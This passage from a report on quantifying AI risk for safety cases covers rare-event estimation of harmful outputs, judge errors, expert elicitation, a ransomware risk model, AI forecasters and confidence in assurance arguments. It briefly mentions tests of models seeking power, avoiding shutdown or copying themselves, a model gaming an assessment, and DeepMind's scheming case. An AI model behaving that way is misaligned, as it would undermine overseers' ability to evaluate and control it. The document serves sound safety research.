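In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has gone from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast is that one query in 10,000 has a probability of at least 10^(−4.5).

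| Number of queries | Exponent | Worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 billion | 1.07 | 0.09 |

Among a billion queries, the worst would produce a harmful answer with probability of about 0.09, although the test itself would almost certainly have produced none. This forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the second measurement were 3 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁶, the probability would fall from 0.09 to 0.01.

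Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000, which is up to almost three orders of magnitude more. The table compares the method's average errors, in orders of magnitude, with those of a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries.

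| Forecast | Error | Error of the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last row is closest to what a safety case needs, and an error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is a factor of 20. For the worst query, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten, and 86% did when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they are not reliable upper bounds.

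In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one fixed sentence, so Jones and colleagues could compute its probability directly from the model's word probabilities. Answers that gave the same information in other words did not count. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 queries, they sampled at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst elicitation probability would exceed one half.

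They also had a model answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of instructions. Their estimates for the worst set of instructions were off by an average of only 0.06 orders of magnitude. Part of this accuracy comes from easy cases, in which some test instructions had already made the unwanted choice more likely than not. Without those cases, the average error was 0.19 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

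All the forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption would fail if attackers adapted to the model or users found new applications for it. Forecasting for a billion queries also means extrapolating to about 10,000 times the 90,000 queries on which Jones and colleagues checked the worst-query forecasts. They argue that reaching billions takes only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot, which may be true, but a kind of query that makes up one in ten million would probably not appear in the test at all.

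### Whole answers to a fixed request

Other researchers hold the query fixed and study the randomness in the answer. Angell and colleagues gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without trying to bypass the models' training. For each request, they compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
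|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time. They alter a copy of the model so that harmful answers become common, sample from the copy, and reweight the answers to correct for the change. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would contain 0.05 harmful ones on average. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The check on these estimates is weak at the low end, though, because the reference sample had 10,000 answers, and a probability of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to only one harmful answer among them.

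*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* estimates probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ by choosing events that are easier to verify. In most of them, a particular word appears in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. The model's own word probabilities then give a precise reference value, even if the word never appears in the sampled texts. The method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for differing too much from the original.

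For 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, about 1,100 samples were enough to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even including the time spent training the copy, computing time fell roughly 950-fold. When the event required three words in any order, the reduction was at most 11-fold, although those events were also less rare. A harmful answer can take far more forms than three words in any order, so the 950-fold figure is probably a poor guide to the reduction for harmful outputs.

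*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* also acknowledges that the observed weights can't reveal a way of failing that the altered copy never produced. Two other methods avoid training a copy but still have to find the failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes small edits to an answer and accepts or rejects each one. In a comparison by the iterative unalignment team, it found no events with a probability below about 10⁻⁵. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples only from the original model and devotes more of its sampling to openings that look likely to lead to the event.

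### Errors of automated judges

Nobody can read three million answers, so Angell and colleagues rely on another language model to score each one for harm. This judge makes mistakes, and they matter more as harm becomes rarer. If p is the true rate of harmful answers, the judge reports

measured rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f

where s is the share of harmful answers that it flags and f is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Suppose p is 10⁻⁴, s is 80% and f is one in a thousand. The measured rate is then 1.08 × 10⁻³, almost eleven times the true rate, and nearly every flagged answer is harmless. A judge that is right 99.9% of the time on harmless text sounds excellent, but it is useless for measuring a rate of 10⁻⁴ unless someone checks what it flags.

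By the same calculation, if the judge wrongly flagged 2 in every 100,000 harmless answers, even a perfectly safe model would show at least one "harmful" answer on about 18% of requests after 10,000 answers to each. Olmo-3-7B had the same share. To produce the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, the judge would have to wrongly flag that model's answers over six times as often. The large differences between models are therefore probably real, but human readers need to confirm the lowest figures.

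False alarms are easy to remove, because the judge flags few answers and people can read them. Missed harmful answers are harder to find, because they are among the many answers the judge passed. They also make the model look safer than it is. A judge that catches half of all harmful answers halves the estimated rate. Importance sampling doesn't correct this, because it gives a more precise estimate of how often the judge would flag an answer but doesn't make the judge more accurate.

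### Assumed queries

Estimating a service's failure probability takes more than the failure rate for one request. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They could predict the average and worst risk for requests outside their sample, but a safety case also has to establish how often users make such requests.

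Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, handle this by assuming that a share η of users are attackers:

P(prohibited answer) ≈ η × P(prohibited answer, given an attack)

In their data, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 5% to 25% of the time at each turn of the conversation. If one user in a thousand is an attacker, the overall rate is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. They estimate this overall rate with a form of subset simulation that uses the judge's internal representation of an answer to measure how close the answer is to being prohibited. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

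The event in this study is rare mainly because η, the share of attackers, is small. If attacks succeed 10% of the time, no special method is needed, because about 900 independent attempts would measure their success rate to within 10% of its value, and multiplying that by η would give the overall rate. Wang and colleagues don't measure η but vary it between scenarios. If the true share were one in 10,000 rather than one in 1,000, the overall rate would be ten times lower. The formula also assumes that ordinary users contribute almost nothing to the overall rate. With one attacker per 1,000 users and a 10% success rate, the overall rate would double if one ordinary query in 10,000 led to a prohibited answer.

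The method uses labelled examples to correct for the difference between its distance measure and the judge's verdict. For another style of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%, and a new one reduced it to 2.9%. Because the labels come from the judge, even a perfect correction can only reproduce the judge's verdicts.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present a method that can test a commercial model without access to its internals. They ran it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations. They generated prompts from random numbers with the help of a second model's vocabulary, so that they could define the prompt distribution exactly. For the two commercial models, they counted an excessively long answer as a failure, which a program can detect without a judge. The results can be used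 to compare models on the same prompts, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates in deployment. They also report that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which uses conversations similar to real ones, loses resolution when events become rare enough.

### What could enter a safety case

Developers can already use some of these methods to disprove a claimed failure rate. An importance-sampling estimate with correct weights is never negative and equals the true rate on average, so it has at most a 1% chance of being 100 or more times the true rate. If a developer claims one harmful answer in a million for a certain set of queries and the estimate is one in 10,000, the claim is almost certainly false, provided people have read the flagged answers and agree that they are harmful.

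Nothing similarly limits how far the estimate can fall below the true probability. An estimate of 10⁻⁸ may be this low because the model is safe or because the altered copy missed the main way of failing. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, their method's estimate is at most 20 times the true probability with 95% confidence. This limits overestimation, but a safety case needs a limit on underestimation. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues don't provide one either, though they could help a developer decide which behaviours to monitor most closely as use grows.

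Plain sampling is still the soundest way to put an upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer. A large developer could run a new model on three million queries drawn at random from its records. If the model gives no harmful answers, the upper bound is 10⁻⁶ per query at 95% confidence, as long as future queries resemble past ones and the model behaves the same way in testing as in use.

The remaining weakness is that the judge may miss harmful answers. The developer could measure how often this happens on a collection of answers that people have labelled as harmful. If the judge catches at least 90% of them, the bound rises only from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. But such a collection contains the kinds of harm that someone has already found, and the judge may be much worse at recognising others. People could instead read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed. If they read 30,000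 and find nothing harmful, they can rule out a rate of missed harm above 10⁻⁴, which would still allow 100,000 harmful answers in a billion queries.

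## Probabilities from expert judgement

Some of the numbers in the previous sections were not measured. Nobody has measured what share of the signs a detector processes lie outside its scope, or what share of a language model's users are attackers, and the assessor's 90% belief in an untested car was largely an educated guess. Where data are missing, engineers can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people who know the subject. The nuclear industry has used it for decades.

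### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

If the experts meet and talk, the first or most senior speaker can sway everyone else towards one number. The Delphi method prevents this by having the experts answer separately and anonymously. A facilitator then shares a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a modified Delphi process that adds a conversation. Experts first estimate alone, then discuss their answers as a group, then estimate again, and the organisers combine the second set of estimates. For each question, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. An expert might say that the camera misses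 between 2% and 15% of snow-covered signs, most likely 6%, and be 80% sure of the range. This format is meant to curb overconfidence.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with individual judgements but ends with a single group judgement. The experts discuss their judgements, then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing all the arguments. This makes the experts confront their disagreements, but it also gives a persuasive expert more influence, and the final distribution doesn't show how much they originally disagreed.

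### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they know how much they know. Besides the real question, they answer test questions to which the organisers have the answers. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, another for 50% and another for 95%. These three values mark out four ranges, and over many questions the true answers should fall into them in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck:

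score = P(χ² ≥ 2N · Σ sᵢ · ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)), summed over the four ranges

Here N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell into range i, pᵢ is the expected share, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.

Suppose a carmaker wants to know the chance that Germany will introduce a new stop sign design within ten years, and three experts first answer 20 test questions. All the inputs are made up.

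| Expert | True answers in each range | Calibration | Information | Share of weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 82.7% | 2% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 17.3% | 10% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.4 | 0.03% | 30% |

The weighted estimate is 3.4%, while a plain average would give 14%. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but half the true answers fell outside them, so C's opinion gets very little weight.

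Cooke and others have tested the method on dozens of past panels. Most individual experts were poorly calibrated, often because their ranges were too narrow. The weighted combination usually beat the plain average. The weights are only useful if skill on the test questions carries over to the real question, which is hard to check when that question is about something that has never happened.

### Why a good record says little about rare events

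An expert whose 5% and 95% values are reliable may still be unable to tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1% and a forecaster says 0.01%, which is ten times too low. On 100 such questions, there is a 90% chance that none of the events happens and the forecaster looks right every time.

The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, barely changes when an expert says 0.01% for an event whose true probability is 0.1%. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The error worsens the expected score by (0.001 − 0.0001)², or about 8 × 10⁻⁷, while answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 such questions without a single event to show with 95% confidence that the probabilities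 were below 0.1%.

Assessors can break a rare event into steps that are each fairly likely and ask experts for the probability of each step. People can practise estimating probabilities of this size, but the final figure also depends on how the steps relate to each other.

### A ransomware attack in steps

SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris, published such a method for AI risks in December 2025. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The result is the expected damage per year, rather than the probability that an AI model fails. The researchers first set a value for each factor for attackers without AI, based on past data and case studies, and have an expert review it. A panel of experts then estimates the factors for attackers who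 have AI of varying ability.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the nine, in which criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The groups break in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, steal and encrypt company data, and demand a ransom.

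The researchers started with affiliates, the individuals and groups who carry out attacks with ransomware they get from an operator, and narrowed them down.

| Group | Assumed share | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight ransomware operators | | 700 |
| Groups of about ten people | About a third, rounded down | 200 |
| Attack companies of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Both encrypt and steal data | 40% | 32 |
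| Break in through a software flaw | 29% | About 10 |

Their range is 1 to 40 groups. The researchers chose the second 40% from conflicting sources. Some sources reported data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, though thieves don't always encrypt the data as well, and the researchers say the true share is unclear. With 83%, the last row would show 19 groups instead of about 9.

To estimate the number of attempts, they reasoned that six people in a group work on attacks and that each attempt takes one person about five days, which allows six attempts a week. That seemed too many for such a small group, so they halved it, which gives about 150 a year. Records of past attacks suggested 350 a year. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

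Ten groups with 200 attempts each make 2,000 attempts a year, but the average is higher because both ranges stretch further up than down. For quantities like these, the method uses a distribution with the mean

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Taking the ends of the stated ranges as the lowest and highest values gives 13.5 groups, 229 attempts per group and about 3,100 attempts in all.

The steps of an attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics such as gaining access and moving from one machine to others. An attack succeeds only if every step does:

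P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

Multiplying the step probabilities doesn't require the steps to be independent, because the experts estimate each probability assuming the previous step succeeded. The calculation is exact if an attack ends at its first failure, since success at one step then implies success at all the earlier ones. Small differences between experts' estimates still accumulate. In a hypothetical seven-step attack, estimates of 70% per step give an overall chance of success of 8%, and estimates of 80% give 21%.

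To account for AI, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The experts imagined an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and estimated each factor for attackers with access to it. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty, giving a range and a written rationale for each of the fifty estimates. They went through the estimates twice.

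A Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others, then links the benchmark results to the factors and the factors to the damage. A computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. Drawing every value from the same expert preserves any tendency that expert has to be pessimistic about everything.

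The calculation assumes that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities and that defenders don't adapt. To use the result in a safety case, a developer would have to multiply it by the chance that attackers get past the model's safeguards. Murray and colleagues left this factor out because determined attackers could get past the safeguards of the time.

### Nine experts, fifty estimates each

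The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. At least three quarters of the simulations produced less damage than the average, because a minority of very high results pulled the average up.

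An expert whose estimate is far from the rest of the group's has reason to be less sure and give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between distance from the group and width of range for each expert. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were hardly less confident when their estimates were far from the group's. This correlation measures consistency, not whether the whole group was wrong. Some answers also suggested fatigue or misunderstanding. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the value without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

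The methodology paper reports one test of the review process, in which researchers altered three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and then sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three altered figures. This suggests that a careful reviewer notices figures that are clearly wrong, but the test involved only one reviewer and can't show that the other nine figures were right. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact results.

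### No catastrophes to compare with

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to test AI risk models without the kind of historical record that flood forecasters use to check theirs. The AI catastrophes that the models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, sources report very different damages. Waiting for enough disasters to test a model would defeat its purpose, and the participants did not find a solution.

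They did suggest partial checks. Analysts can vary each input and see whether the conclusion changes, which shows where an error would matter but not whether there is one. Experimenters can also test single steps. In an uplift study, they compare how well novices given access to an AI model and novices without it complete a hacking challenge. This provides real evidence, but only about one factor at a time. If a trial confirmed the success rate in the ransomware example but the estimated number of groups was four times too low, the estimated damage would still be four times too low.

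Baselines will become harder to measure too. As AI spreads into ordinary criminal work, there will be fewer attacks without it to compare with.

Two further problems matter especially for safety cases. A set of scenarios covers only some of the ways harm can occur, so its total is closer to a lower bound on the risk than to the upper bound a safety case needs. Most current models also treat their factors as independent. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and Jackson and colleagues expect many to be related, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

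### Direct forecasts of AI catastrophe

Asking experts directly for the final probability takes much less work. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, and the panel answered a similar question.

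It contrasts these figures with the 25% chance that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave for what it describes as human extinction within the next few decades. If Amodei meant extinction literally, the disagreement is larger than the difference in percentages, because extinction is a narrower event than the death of one person in ten. If he meant any very bad outcome, the numbers are hardly comparable.

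*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts, reported much higher probabilities than the institute's panel did. Its participants judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. If each probability were exactly 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71% if the risks were independent, and still 5% if they could only occur together. Unless the two panels disagree enormously, "catastrophic" must have meant something much milder in the Delphi study.

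Forecasters can make such questions more useful by adding a condition. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper describes work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead on epidemics caused by a lone attacker. One of their questions is how much the probability of such an epidemic would rise if AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. An experiment could establish whether AI has this effect on undergraduates, though the probability of an epidemic would still be a judgement.

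### Language models as experts

Experts are scarce and get tired, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, simulated a Delphi panel with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model), each given a role such as economist or policy analyst. The panel forecast 100 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes became known after the model's training data ended. The copies saw each other's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds.

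The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, but calibration is only part of accuracy. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a panel that said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't. The simulated panel did avoid extreme probabilities. It also gave more weight to copies that changed their answers least between rounds, whereas Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who are right. The copies tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong, which could be a useful warning sign, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

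Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight possible flaws in a safety case on cyberattacks. It estimated a 62% to 73% chance that each of seven flaws was real, and a 19% chance for the eighth, which was that a model schemes to get around its fine-tuning. Each figure varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points over ten repetitions, so the procedure is reproducible, but a model would repeat a mistaken estimate just as consistently.

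SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI in all nine of its attack scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, the total would be 0.3³ = 0.027 of the human figure. Claude's estimates of the increase in risk actually differed from the human ones by more than a factor of ten in places.

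In two other scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to the best AI of the time. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's judgement that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow, symmetrical ranges it gave where the baseline had long upper tails. Cutting off an upper tail lowers the average even if nothing else changes, so some of the apparent drop in risk comes from how Claude expresses uncertainty.

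Newer models forecast much better. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on its ForecastBench test. In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

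| Catastrophe by the end of the year | Expert panel | AIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Caused by AI, 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Any cause, 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Any cause, 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The models' forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The dashboard also shows how the forecasts depend on AI progress. When each model assumed that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%.

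Parity with superforecasters is good evidence that these models can forecast ordinary events, but weak evidence for AIRO's estimate of a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within twelve months, because no realistic number of test questions would be enough to distinguish 0.01% from 0.1%. Jackson and colleagues add that ForecastBench has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

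Agreement among the four models is also less reassuring than agreement among four people. Averaging n forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ reduces random error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At the correlation of 0.77 from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, four models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters, and a panel of 50 is worth 1.3. Nine people with a correlation of 0.2, which is typical for humans, are worth 3.5. AIRO's models may well share more than most, since two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all of them could have learned from the same published forecasts.

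Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is being assessed. A model that recognises an assessment could give answers that serve some other aim. Because there are so few human experts, the researchers don't want to rule out such estimates, but they call for combining them with human oversight and checking them much more thoroughly.

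### Asking insurers to price scenarios

A panel of human experts or AI models can only estimate the probability of a disaster that someone has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) therefore proposes that one team write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, while insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The teams would repeat this regularly to keep expanding the list of imagined events.

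They take their model from terrorism insurance in the United States. For a 2024 exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

Underwriters are used to pricing rare events, and a specific story gives them something definite to price. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the exercise to temper exaggerated fears, because someone has to assign a probability to the whole chain of events. But detail can also exaggerate fears, because each added detail often makes a story sound more convincing even though it makes the story less probable. The proposal is also not meant to sell insurance, so the underwriters might have no money at stake to keep them careful.

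The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only half of the task, because insurers estimate the losses if the bomb goes off, not the probability that it will. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would cost $100 billion. If such an attack happens once in 500 years, the expected loss is $200 million a year. If it happens once in 5,000 years, the expected loss is $20 million a year. Insurers could estimate the $100 billion in the same way, but someone would still have to estimate how often such an attack happens.

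## Risk claims and confidence figures for frontier AI models

An assessor can assign a probability to an argument as well as to an event. Argument confidence is the probability that a safety case's top claim is true. It depends on all the claims and evidence below that claim, so researchers have tried to calculate it from them. Developers of frontier AI models mostly describe their risks in words rather than numbers, and current rules allow this.

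### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Assessors first check that each conclusion follows logically from the claims below it. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, and resolve them before assigning probabilities.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. In this part, the developer claims that it could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this:

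- Monitoring detects every such attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of the detection.
- The model goes offline within one day of the safety case becoming invalid.

Each of the three has one probability for its evidence and another for the conditions under which that evidence counts. A seventh probability covers whether the three claims together are enough. If each of the seven components holds with 99.3% confidence, the two methods give

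multiplying: 0.993⁷ = 0.952

adding doubts: 1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951

Both methods assume that the conclusion fails if any of the seven components fails. Multiplying also assumes that the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding doubts doesn't need it, just as adding failure rates at an OR gate doesn't. If all seven components always held or failed together, the confidence would be 99.3%. The true figure therefore lies between 95.1% and 99.3%, however the components are related.

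Barrett and colleagues worked backwards from the 95%. They doubt anyone could justify 99.3% for claims about uncertain future events. In their illustration with less favourable inputs, the three claims have confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying these gives 22%, and adding the doubts gives zero, because they total more than 100%. A complete safety case is also much larger than this fragment. With a hundred components at 99.3% each, multiplying gives 50% and adding doubts gives 30%. Reaching 95% would take about 99.95% confidence in each.

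Even 95% confidence may not be enough, because a small chance of something much worse can account for most of the risk, as in Strigini's airliner example. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the same weighted sum, with one risk if the argument is correct and another if it is wrong. Suppose a safety case puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but the chance is 1% if the argument is wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 500 times the claimed figure. Reducing the overall risk to two in a million would require cutting doubt about the whole argument to one in 10,000, or about one in 70,000 for each of seven components.

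### How the claims support the conclusion

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both methods but no longer recommend either for general use. One problem is that each added claim that is at all uncertain lowers the result, so a more thorough safety case tends to look worse. In their new approach, the formula depends on how the claims support the conclusion. They show the effect on three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

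| Relationship between the three claims | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown (adding doubts) | At least 55% |
| All needed and independent (multiplying) | 61.2% |
| All needed in sequence, with the second at 89% and the third at 95% once the earlier ones hold | 76.1% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk (average) | 85% |
| Each addresses the whole conclusion, with complete overlap | 90% |
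| Each addresses the whole conclusion, with independent doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of formula can therefore matter more than the confidence in any single claim. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying is exactly right for the cyberattack example because each step depends on the one before, and their new approach gives the same 22%.

If an assessor is 95% sure that each of twenty hazards is under control, the average confidence is 95%, which is the chance that whichever hazard comes up next is under control. The chance that all twenty are under control is 36% if the hazards are independent. For a model that people query billions of times a day, the chance that all the hazards are under control is often the relevant figure.

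In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, extra evidence in favour of a claim lowers confidence in it, which it shouldn't do. An assessor is 95% confident in the claim because of testing and 90% confident because of a separate analysis of the code. If the doubts are independent, the two together give 99.5%. The assessor is only 90% sure of that independence, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. But by their rule for doubts that overlap completely, the assessor would still have 95% confidence if the independence failed, which makes the overall figure about 99%.

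### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

The most detailed criticism of such calculations comes from Graydon and Holloway (2016) at NASA's Langley Research Center. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they examined twelve earlier methods and found examples of implausible results from nine of them.

In one example, Graydon and Holloway took an argument covering 21 hazards and changed the evidence about one of them so that it strongly suggested the hazard remained. The calculated support for the claim that the system is safe fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or its evidence, and the support dropped to 0.08. With another method, they cut the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1%, and confidence in safety fell from 89% to 86%.

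Bloomfield and Rushby answer that Assurance 2.0 would have rejected these arguments before any calculation, because a claim with such poor support fails the logical check. Their formula also multiplies by the confidence in the list of hazards, so a nearly worthless list would bring the result close to zero.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about splitting and merging claims. If one claim has 95% confidence and another 50%, the average is 72.5%, but splitting the first claim into ten parts at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because hazards usually divide naturally. Weighting each part by its share of the risk would solve the problem, since the ten parts would then share the original claim's weight, but someone has to estimate those weights.

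The replies address the arithmetic but not Graydon and Holloway's other objection, that nobody has a trustworthy source for the inputs. The main evidence they found that any of the twelve methods worked was an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people reach similar figures for the same argument, and whether systems with low confidence figures have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confidence is a subjective judgement and describe the inputs to one of their own examples as "plucked from the air". They recommend the calculations for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence would help most. This is reasonable because rough numbers can still reveal the weakest part of an argument, but it doesn't make the final percentage reliable.

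A developer can also gain confidence by claiming less. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto for the method, describes an assessor who is 90% confident that a system meets safety integrity level 3. With some further assumptions and modelling, the assessor might be 99% confident that it is better than level 2, which may be enough. This works only if the claim is on a scale, so that the developer can choose a weaker one, as at Sizewell B.

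### DeepMind's scheming case

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro has no such scale. Its top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm when used inside the company, even if it was misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. It uses tests to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities and so could not scheme, or pursue such goals covertly.

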